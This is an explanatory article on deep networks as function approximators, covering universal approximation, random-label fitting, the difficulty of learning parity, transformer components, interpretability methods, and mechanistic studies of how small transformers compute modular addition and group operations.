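# Deep networks as function approximators, and how their internal mechanisms differ from human thinking

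## Function approximation and what it leaves open

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Engineers collect examples of inputs paired with the outputs they want, and a computer changes the numbers a little at a time until the function's outputs come close to those in the examples. Networks trained this way label photographs, play chess and write text. The adjustment depends only on how well the outputs match, so a trained network may produce them by steps that nobody designed and that no person would take. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine trained networks to find those steps.

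The common summary that a sufficiently trained network will match its target, whether or not anyone understands the task, is roughly right, but it depends heavily on what "sufficiently" means. Many different internal mechanisms can also produce the same outputs.

### A function with adjustable numbers

The basic part of a network is the unit, or neuron. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number (a weight), adds up the results, adds one more number (a bias), and passes the total through a fixed curve, the activation function. One popular curve, the ReLU, leaves positive totals alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Units side by side make a layer, and in a deep network each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. With a single "hidden" layer of m units between input and output, the whole network is

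F(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ)

where x is the list of input numbers, σ is the activation function, and the a's, w's and b's are the adjustable numbers, or parameters.

Without the curve, layers would only rescale and add, and any stack of them would collapse into one weighted sum. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) gives the classic small example of what a hidden layer makes possible. The XOR function takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No single threshold unit can compute it, because no straight line separates the two input pairs that should give 1 from the two that should give 0. If a hidden layer has one unit that computes "at least one" and another that computes "not both", the final unit only has to check that both are on. The hidden layer's re-description of the input is an example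 of what researchers call a representation, the pattern of internal activity by which a network encodes some property of its input.

The target function is the mapping from inputs to outputs that the training examples illustrate. The training distribution is the set of inputs from which the examples are drawn, together with how often each occurs. Inputs unlike these are out of distribution. The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the target, averaged over examples.

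Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly adjusting the parameters. The computer works out how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient, and the computer uses it to move each parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss and η for the step size. Going through every example before each step would take too much computation, so in practice each step uses a small random batch, and the method is called stochastic gradient descent. The same basic method is used to train a network on XOR and to train GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) cites GPT-3's 175 billion parameters to give a sense of scale.

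### Where the loss is lowest

The right output is often a probability. A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the training text.

A coin shows which probabilities make this loss smallest. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a model has to state a probability q of heads before each toss. Its loss is −ln q when heads comes up and −ln(1 − q) when tails does, so over many tosses the average is

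L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

At q = 0.7 this comes to 0.611 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). At q = 0.5 it is 0.693, and at q = 0.9 about 0.765, so the overconfident guess of 0.9 gives a higher loss than the uninformed guess of 0.5. The slope of the curve, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.7, and the curve bends upwards everywhere, so that is the only minimum. Its value, 0.611, is the coin's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the coin is, and no model can get below it.

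The same holds for any number of outcomes. *TokenPB* (2026), a robotics paper, includes the short standard proof, which uses Gibbs's inequality to show that, for each input taken separately, the expected cross-entropy has a unique minimum at the true conditional probabilities. So the target function of a language model is a set of probabilities for what comes next. As Aboulalaâ points out, a high probability means that a continuation is typical, not necessarily correct, and no term in the loss refers to the world that the text is about.

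The proof, however, concerns the expected loss under the true distribution, while training uses a finite corpus. Aboulalaâ distinguishes between the unknown distribution of the language, the frequencies in the corpus, and the family of distributions that the network can express. The training loss reaches its absolute minimum when the model's probabilities match the corpus frequencies. A model that matched them exactly would give probability zero to every passage not in the corpus, so it would be useless for new text. The aim is for the network to treat similar contexts similarly, so that an observation in one carries over to others. The network's architecture and the course of training, rather than the loss, determine which contexts count as similar.

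### The universal approximation theorem

The universal approximation theorem is the best-known result on what networks of this form can express, leaving training aside. It states that for any continuous function f of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, and any tolerance ε > 0, there is a network F with one hidden layer for which |F(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε at every point x in that range. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved this for continuous activation functions that tend to 0 far to the left and 1 far to the right. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved a similar result by a different method for a wider class of targets, including functions with jumps, given enough hidden units. Leshno and colleagues (1993) showed that every continuous activation function works except polynomials.

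Cybenko's proof works by contradiction and doesn't give the weights. A simpler version, which Mukherjee and Talukdar prove in a few lines, is more instructive. It takes a function f with one input between 0 and 1 and a slope that never exceeds C in size, and it uses units that jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold. The construction divides the interval into C/ε equal pieces, puts one unit's threshold at the start of each piece, and sets that unit's output weight to the change in f since the previous threshold. The sum of the units' weighted outputs is a step function that stays within ε of f. With C = 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, a hundred units are enough.

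That network is a lookup table. Its weights store the values of f at a hundred points, and its builder doesn't need to know why f takes those values.

The table grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For d inputs and a grid of cells with side δ, the corresponding construction needs on the order of (1/δ)ᵈ units. At δ = 0.1, that is about a hundred units for two inputs and about 10⁷⁸⁴ for a small grey image of 28 by 28 pixels. Finer tolerances can require more units under any construction with a single hidden layer. *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature* (2024) explains that, with two or more inputs, no fixed number of units in that layer is enough for every continuous function at every tolerance.

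Functions with the right structure need far fewer units. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) compares the grid with a 1993 theorem by Andrew Barron, which doesn't use one. Under that theorem, if a function satisfies a condition on its frequency content, the squared error of a network with k hidden units falls like 1/k. Depth can also help. In 2016, Matus Telgarsky described functions that narrow deep networks represent efficiently but shallower ones need exponentially many units to match. The number of units needed therefore depends heavily on the function, and the universal theorem, which covers all continuous functions, provides no estimate of it.

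The theorem also does not show how to find the weights. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that an excellent set of weights may exist that gradient descent never finds.

The guarantee that the network F is within ε of f holds only for inputs between 0 and 1, so F may output anything at an input of 3. Training gives a weaker assurance even inside that range, because it minimizes an average loss. Zhao distinguishes closeness at every point from closeness on average under the data distribution, and a function can be close on average but far off on inputs that rarely occur. If some kind of input makes up one in a million examples, a network can get every one of them wrong and its accuracy will fall by only 0.0001 percentage points.

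### Labels with nothing in them

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) directly tested whether real networks, trained in practice, have the capacity that the theory allows. They took CIFAR10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with one picked at random, so one frog might be labelled "truck" and the next "ship". Then they trained ordinary image classifiers on these images, with the same settings they had used with the correct labels.

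The figures below are for runs without data augmentation or weight decay (a penalty on large weights). When trained on the true labels, all three networks classified 100% of the training images correctly.

| Network | New images, true labels | Training images, random labels | New images, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
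| Plain network, three hidden layers | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Zhang and colleagues trained an Inception network on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, with the labels randomized. Without any retuning, the network got 95.20% of the random training labels right. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n examples with d inputs each. For their version of CIFAR10, that is 102,352 weights, and the smaller Inception network they used on it had about 1.65 million.

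AlexNet with weight decay switched on failed to converge on the random labels, so the capacity to fit them depends on the training set-up. A network can also learn something useful while fitting random labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training on random labels first sometimes helps a network when it is later trained on real ones, presumably because the images still have structure.

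The experiment shows that a perfect fit to the training examples is weak evidence about what a network has learned. The same architecture, with the same settings, reached 100% on both the true labels and the random ones, but only training on the true labels helped it classify new photographs. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the remaining puzzle of why the learning algorithm generalises well even though it does not choose from a simple class of models.

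### A rule that gradient descent misses

Parity is the opposite case, because a network can represent it but fail to learn it. The task is to determine whether a chosen subset of positions in a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) picked the subset at random and trained a network on random bit strings with the correct answers, without giving it the subset. The network had one hidden layer with ten times as many units as input bits, which they proved is enough to represent every parity function exactly. Accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as the strings got longer, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than chance within any reasonable training time.

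The reason is that any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so a guess that has 29 of the 30 positions right scores the same as one that has them all wrong. For 30 bits there are 2³⁰ possible subsets, a little over a billion. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that the amount by which the gradient varies with the choice of subset is at most G²/2ᵈ, where d is the number of bits and G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. At any given setting of the weights, then, the downhill direction is almost the same whichever subset is the true one, so following it does little to find that subset. A wider or deeper network doesn't help, since the bound holds for every architecture.

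Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, restate this limit in the usual theoretical model of gradient descent, where the learner receives only averages over the data. Networks of modest size can express parities, but no method of this kind can learn the whole class in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of bits. They also studied a simplified kind of model that, under some conditions, has no false valleys where gradient descent can get stuck. Parity instead produces very flat stretches in this model, and they suggest that these slow learning down.

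*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) notes that the 2017 theorem does not prove that stochastic gradient descent can never learn a parity. The right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs.

The difficulty also depends on whether the relevant subset of bits is unknown; when the designer knows that every bit counts, a suitable recurrent network learns parity. Small subsets are easier than large ones. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture that ordinary fully connected networks need at least on the order of dᵏ⁻¹ steps to learn a parity over k of d bits, which for 30 bits is 900 when k is 3 and about 20 trillion when k is 10. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) notes that a transformer can solve the problem by working through about log k intermediate steps, and that networks can also solve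 it when their training strings are unbalanced in a particular way. The claim that gradient descent struggles with parity therefore applies when the inputs are uniform and the final answer is the only signal.

### The claim with its conditions

A sufficiently trained network approximates its target function under three conditions. First, the network must be large enough, and have a suitable architecture, for some setting of its parameters to come close to the target. Second, gradient descent must reach such a setting from its starting point, using the available data and loss. Third, the training examples must be numerous enough, and the learned solution of the right kind, for a close match on those examples to carry over to new ones. If all three conditions hold, the network's outputs match the target on inputs from the training distribution, except possibly on rare ones. The conditions don't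 establish how the network behaves on inputs from outside that distribution.

The ingredients are an architecture, examples, a loss and a rule for updating parameters, and a person can assemble all of them without understanding how the task is done. The networks fitted the random labels even though there was nothing in them to understand. The experimenters understood parity, which takes one sentence to explain, but their understanding did not help their network learn it.

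Knowledge of the task isn't required, but it can help when someone turns it into architecture, data or extra training signals. On ImageNet with true labels, Zhang and colleagues raised accuracy on new images from 59.80% to 72.95% by adding altered copies of the photographs (crops, changes of brightness), which draws on the human knowledge that a cropped dog is still a dog. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed networks several small images of lines and asked whether the number sloping one way was odd or even. Networks that also received the slope of each line as a training signal did better after 2,500 steps than networks without it did after 20,000.

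The conditions also do not determine which method the network uses. Suppose a network trains on sums of two digits, but only on the 55 of the 100 possible pairs that add up to 9 or less. It could add the digits, add them and drop any tens, or store the 55 answers in a table and give 0 for everything else. All three procedures have zero loss on the training examples, but for 7 + 5 they give 12, 2 and 0. Holding back some of the small sums as a test would expose the table, but it would not distinguish the first two procedures, because they give the same answer whenever the sum is 9 or less.

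Real networks are in the same position on a larger scale. Zhang and colleagues observe that even a linear model with more parameters than examples has infinitely many settings that fit the examples perfectly, and that one can deliberately choose a setting that gives random answers on everything else. Inductive bias is whatever makes training favour one solution over others that fit equally well. The solution can also change during a single training run. In some tasks, a network first memorises its examples and finds a general rule only much later, a delay researchers call grokking.

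### Outputs, representations and procedures

Two different procedures can also agree on every input. To multiply a whole number by five, one can add five copies of it together, or put a zero on the end and halve the result. Both methods always give the same answer, so we can't tell which was used by looking at the answers alone.

The neuroscientist David Marr gave this distinction its standard form in his book *Vision* (1982). He proposed that an information-processing system needs explaining at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the appropriate thing to compute. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the system encodes its inputs and outputs and the steps it uses to turn one into the other. The level of implementation covers the physical parts. Marr's example was a cash register, which computes addition. It may hold the numbers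 in decimal or binary, which affects how it carries digits, and it may use metal wheels or transistors to do so.

We learn little from the fact that networks run on chips and brains on cells, so the interesting comparisons between networks and people are at the upper two levels. It helps to split these comparisons into three groups.

A network can differ from a person in its outputs, its representations, or its procedure. Errors are the most informative outputs. Someone who forgets a carry is off by ten, so a system that is usually off by one is probably not carrying digits in the same way. Two systems can give the same answers with different representations, for example if one represents two inputs as similar and the other represents them as distinct. The procedure is the steps a system follows, which in a trained network are usually called its mechanism.

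If a network and a person make different errors on the same inputs, something inside them must differ, though perhaps only how much each has practised. Matching answers are weak evidence that they represent the inputs in the same way, and even weaker evidence that they follow the same steps, because different calculations can start from the same representation. Finding the steps a network follows requires looking inside it.

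### The parts of a transformer

Many of the networks whose internal mechanisms researchers have studied are transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT, Claude and other language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes the transformer as a set of parts that all read from and write to one shared channel.

The text enters the network as tokens, and the network replaces each token with a long list of numbers called its embedding. Each position in the text has its own residual stream, a list of numbers that starts as the embedding and passes up through the layers. Each layer only adds to the stream, so at any depth the stream equals the embedding plus everything that earlier parts of the network have added. This makes it easier to work out what each part contributed.

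Two kinds of component add to the stream, attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query, a key and a value for each position. It compares a position's query with the keys of the positions that position can attend to, and copies over their values in proportion to how well query and key match. In "Anna dropped the glass because she", a head at "she" might bring over information from "Anna". MLP layers work on one position at a time. Each is a small network of the kind in the formula for F above, with a hidden layer that is usually much wider than the stream.

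After the last layer, the network compares the final stream with a stored list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary to get one score per token, called a logit. To get the probabilities used in the cross-entropy, it raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three candidate tokens become probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

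### Features, probes and interventions

Studying what activates single neurons, the natural first approach, works only sometimes because many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated. A popular explanation is superposition, in which the network encodes more properties than it has neurons, so each property is spread over many neurons and each neuron helps encode many properties. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models.

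Researchers therefore mostly look for features. A feature is a direction or pattern in the network's activity that stands for one identifiable property, such as "this text is in French". A circuit is a group of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. Barez and colleagues use the word "feature" only for patterns that also affect the network's behaviour, and they warn that many of the candidates that automatic methods produce may have no such effect.

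A probe is a simple model, often just a weighted sum, that researchers train to predict some property of the input from the network's activity. If it succeeds on new examples, the activity contains that information in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it. For example, a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative may well encode each review's length without using it to classify the review. A probe can also fail when the information is present, because a weighted sum cannot read every form in which a network might encode it. A more powerful probe could read it, but a powerful enough probe may compute the property itself.

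In an intervention, researchers change part of the network's activity and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. They can remove that part (ablation), replace it with the network's activity on a different input, or push the activity along a feature's direction. If erasing the supposed "length" direction changes none of the verdicts, that is evidence against length playing a role. If pushing along a "French" direction makes the model continue an English text in French, the direction can affect which language the model writes in.

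Interventions provide the strongest evidence available, but it is still partial. When researchers remove one part of a network, other parts sometimes compensate, so an unchanged output does not prove that the part was unused. A successful intervention identifies one way the network produces its output, and there may be others. For example, Barez and colleagues note that other researchers found a single direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing a request, but the model may also represent refusal in ways that nobody has identified. Findings from one model or set of inputs may also not apply to another.

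All these methods depend on researchers having some idea of what to look for, or at least recognising it when they see it. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may have concepts that are stable and useful to it but for which people have no word, and they note that most research looks for concepts people already understand. This bias is a problem for comparing networks with people, because researchers are most likely to miss the mechanisms that are least like human thinking.

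## Modular arithmetic: adding by rotating around a circle

Modular addition is one of the few tasks for which researchers have worked out almost every step a trained network takes. It works like adding hours on a clock, where 5 hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock because the count starts again after 12. Any whole number can replace 12. Modulo 113, for example, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and 50 + 70 is 7 because 120 is 7 more than 113.

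*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) trained a small transformer on this task. The model had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. Its input was three tokens (the two numbers a and b, then an equals sign), and its output was a probability for each of the 113 possible answers. It trained on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs (30%). It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 8 comes after 7, or that numbers have sizes. Training also included weight decay, the penalty on large weights.

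The network soon gave the right answer for every training pair, but its answers to the other 70% of pairs stayed poor. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose suddenly to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Power and colleagues first reported this delay, known as grokking, in 2022.

### Numbers as angles

The network adds by rotation. Each number can be pictured as the position of a hand on a dial with 113 marks. On the simplest dial, each unit moves the hand one mark, so 50 is at mark 50. The network uses dials on which each unit moves the hand k marks, where k is the dial's frequency. This puts the number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

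At frequency 14, the number 50 moves the hand 700 marks, which is six full turns and 22 marks. The number 70 moves it 980 marks, which is eight full turns and 76 marks. The 22 and 76 marks add up to 98, which is the position of the number 7, since 14 × 7 = 98. Full turns don't change where the hand ends up, just as multiples of 113 don't change the result of addition modulo 113.

A network works with lists of numbers, so it stores each position on a dial as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle.

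1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) at each key frequency.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the coordinates of the sum, using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each candidate answer c, the final weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). The values of cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each candidate, so this step is only a weighted sum.
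4. The candidate's logit is the total of these cosines over the key frequencies.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime, that happens only when c is the right answer. One frequency would therefore be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. At frequency 14, going eight numbers further moves the hand 112 marks, one short of a full turn, so the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998 when the right answer 7 scores 1. Other frequencies separate the two easily. These are the scores for 50 + 70 if all five frequencies have equal weight:

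| Candidate | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 15 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 23 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

After 7, the network's method gives its highest scores to 23 and 104, which are each 16 steps from 7 in opposite directions around the circle. A person who made a mistake in this sum would more probably say 8, but the network's method scores 8 far lower than 23 or 104.

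### Four lines of evidence

Nanda and colleagues first noticed periodic patterns throughout the network. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each. Applied to the embedding, it showed appreciable strength at only six of the 56 available frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of those. Attention scores, neuron activity and logits all rose and fell at these frequencies as a and b changed.

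The weights then showed that the network used the identities. The matrix that converts neuron activity into logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, with a remainder of less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. Along each direction, the cosine or sine of w(a+b) explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance in the neurons' activity. The formula in step 4 explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

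Individual neurons were also consistent with this explanation. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple combination of sines and cosines at one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activity.

The fourth line of evidence was a set of interventions:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
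| Remove everything except the key frequencies from the logits | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activity | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

The last row matters most because it shows that, without the ten directions, the network did worse than blind guessing. Giving all 113 answers the same probability would produce a loss of 4.73. The differences among the other rows are small in absolute terms because the loss is already close to zero, but they show that the network did slightly better without everything outside the proposed mechanism. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it.

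Nanda and colleagues found the same pattern with other prime moduli, numbers of layers and amounts of training data. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circular arrangement as recurring across many studies of modular addition, and *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that networks trained with a different learning rule also use a small set of frequencies. In *Assign and Add* (2026), the network had to look up the values of variables before adding them. Its attention heads fetched the values and passed them to an MLP layer, which did the modular addition.

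### What happens during the delay

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final mechanism, they could look for it in copies of the network saved earlier in training, using two measurements. For the restricted loss, they kept only the key frequencies in the logits, so this loss falls as the circular method develops. For the excluded loss, they removed only those frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs, so it stays low as long as the network can use memorised answers.

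For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training pairs. Its loss on them fell, and removing the key frequencies made no difference. A circuit formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400. The ordinary training and test losses hardly moved, but the restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose, which means the network was gradually switching from recalling the training answers to computing them by rotation. During the cleanup phase, which lasted until about epoch 14,000, weight decay removed the remaining memorised answers and the test loss dropped suddenly.

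So the network had already built the general method before its test accuracy jumped. Its mechanism changed for 8,000 epochs without any visible change in its answers. *Where Grokking Happens* (2026) reports that, in the small transformers it examined, the modules that were important during memorisation stayed in use through grokking, but the way they encoded information changed.

Weight decay seems to drive the change. With less of it, the networks took much longer to grok, and without it or some other form of regularisation, they didn't grok at all. One explanation, which a later section examines, is that rotation fits the data as well as memorisation does but with smaller weights. This doesn't explain why the general method consists of waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives the waves from the training data. Each row of an addition table is the previous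 row shifted by one place. Sines and cosines are the patterns that keep their shape under such shifts. Early in training, each frequency therefore grows almost independently of the others, and weight decay eliminates those that start too weak.

### Slices of a pizza

Step 2 of the algorithm multiplies cosines and sines of a by cosines and sines of b. Most of a network can't do that directly, because its layers only form weighted sums and apply a curve, but attention can, because it multiplies values by weights that depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues removed this ability by fixing all the attention weights at the same constant. Their networks, trained on addition modulo 59, still reached 100% accuracy and still arranged the numbers in circles. But the networks used the circles differently from the Clock algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had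 found, and Zhong and colleagues called this other method the Pizza algorithm.

The Pizza algorithm takes the average of the two points, which lies inside the circle, halfway along the straight line between them. By another school identity, the coordinates of this midpoint are

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The part in the second bracket points in the direction of half the sum's angle. All pairs with the same sum therefore have their midpoints on one line through the centre. The factor in front can be negative, which puts the midpoint on the far side of the centre, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc. To find the right pair of slices, the network needs only absolute values, and two ReLU units can compute one, since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). Because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, absolute values can also double the half-angle. Each candidate's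 score comes out as

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't change which one scores highest, but it shrinks all the scores when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Their sums are 8 and 10, but both midpoints fall at the centre, so the method cannot distinguish the two sums.

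Using more circles gets around this weakness, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, while a Clock network with three circles scored 100%. Zhong and colleagues also isolated each of the main circles in the Pizza network and found that the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its output scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

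They then varied the strength of attention between constant and fully learned. Networks changed from Pizza to Clock over a narrow range of strengths, and wider networks needed stronger attention to change. Many networks used neither method in a recognisable form. Of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy, only 34% passed a strict test for circular embeddings, compared with between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain those methods.

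Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the division into Clock and Pizza. They downloaded the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined all the neurons of one frequency together. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the same filled disc, the shape that averaging produces. They also proved that if each neuron in the first layer adds a wave in a to a wave in b, the result must be a disc or a torus (the surface of a ring), not the Clock's circle. After checking hundreds of trained networks, they concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". The two groups disagree about how networks compute the angle of a + b, but both find inputs arranged on circles and final scores that peak at the right sum.

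### Shuffling five objects

Modular addition is a simple example of what mathematicians call a group, a set of things that combine by a consistent rule and whose effects can be undone. Another group contains the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two means doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order matters. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) points out that the held-out pairs in this task contain no new rearrangements, only new combinations of them.

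Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks on this group and six others and proposed a generalised Clock. Mathematicians can represent each member of a group by a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them. For each possible answer c, it then multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes c and adds up the diagonal. The total is largest when c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the total is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), the same score as in the Clock. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the activity that matched the most important set of matrices, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

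In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up and found a different algorithm. In their 128 networks, almost every neuron sorted rearrangements into a few classes according to a shared property, such as which object ends up in first place. These classes are called cosets, and they are copies of a smaller group inside the larger one. A typical neuron gives each of the two rearrangements being combined a value of 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. The two values cancel if and only if the combination puts object 5 in first place. Twenty-five facts of this kind, one for each pairing of object and place, are enough to identify any rearrangement.

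Stander and colleagues tested three predictions of this account. Reversing the sign of one of the two values should prevent the cancellation, and it reduced accuracy from 99.99% to zero. Reversing both should change nothing, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Replacing each ReLU with an absolute value should help, because a ReLU outputs zero for every negative total as well as for true cancellations, and the loss fell from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The matrix account doesn't predict this improvement, and they found no evidence of matrix multiplication beyond the trivial case that distinguishes even rearrangements from odd ones.

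They also proved that counting shared classes produces scores that correlate with the diagonal totals, so most of the earlier evidence, including the ablations, fits both accounts. Removing some activity shows that the network needs it, but the result can be consistent with two different descriptions of what that activity encodes. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues have since proposed another description of the circuit in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024).

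### One procedure or several

The Chinese remainder theorem, a result in number theory, may connect these findings. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Several numbers fit each remainder, but only 10 fits both. Addition modulo 91 therefore splits into two easier additions, modulo 7 and modulo 13, and the answer is the one number from 0 to 90 that has both resulting remainders.

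The modulus 113 is prime, so it doesn't split in this way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that networks do something similar with approximate classes. At frequency 14, the numbers 7, 15 and 23, which are eight apart, are next to each other on the dial, and a neuron that responds to one responds nearly as strongly to the others. The paper calls such a group an approximate coset. Frequency 35 puts 7 and 15 on opposite sides of its dial. Each frequency leaves a different set of candidates, and the right answer is in every set.

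McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 113, their bound implies that four randomly chosen frequencies have at least an even chance of scoring the right answer above every wrong one by more than a tenth of the right answer's score. Eight are enough for a modulus a hundred times larger. The number of frequencies in their trained networks closely followed this logarithmic growth. When they replaced the neurons' activity with fitted waves, the networks stayed accurate across many architectures and training settings, including networks of up to four layers. For modulus 66, which is not prime, the networks favoured frequencies that correspond to exact remainders.

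McCracken and colleagues present this as a template that covers the Clock, the Pizza and the coset circuits for rearrangements. Whether these networks share "one algorithm" depends on how much detail counts as part of the algorithm. Two programs can follow the same overall plan with different intermediate steps, and a Pizza network still gives less confident answers when a and b are opposite each other on a circle, which the Clock as described would not do. The template has been checked only for addition and rearrangements, which are two extremes, and most groups lie between them. It also doesn't explain why one-layer networks without a learned embedding use every available frequency, while those with an embedding or another layer use only a handful.

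### Multiplication in the wrong order

Small transformers also grok multiplication modulo 113, but for several years they seemed to use a much more complicated method for it than for addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) applied Fourier analysis to networks trained on a range of modular operations and found a different pattern for each. For multiplication, it and another 2024 study reported a dense spectrum, with strength spread over all the frequencies.

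Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, shows that the complication came from the order in which researchers had listed the numbers. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and modular arithmetic has its own version, the discrete logarithm. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through every number except zero:

| Power of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

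The discrete logarithm of a number is the exponent that produces it. To multiply 2 by 6 modulo 7, one adds their logarithms, 2 and 3, and looks up the sum, 5, in the top row. The answer is also 5, which is correct because 12 is 5 more than 7. If the logarithms add up to more than 5, the count goes back to 0 after 5, so multiplying modulo 7 is the same as adding the logarithms modulo 6.

Modulo 113, the powers of 3 also reach every number from 1 to 112, in the order 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 17, 51, 40 and so on. A smooth wave along this sequence looks like noise when plotted in numerical order. The usual Fourier transform, which uses waves that are smooth in numerical order, needs every frequency to describe it.

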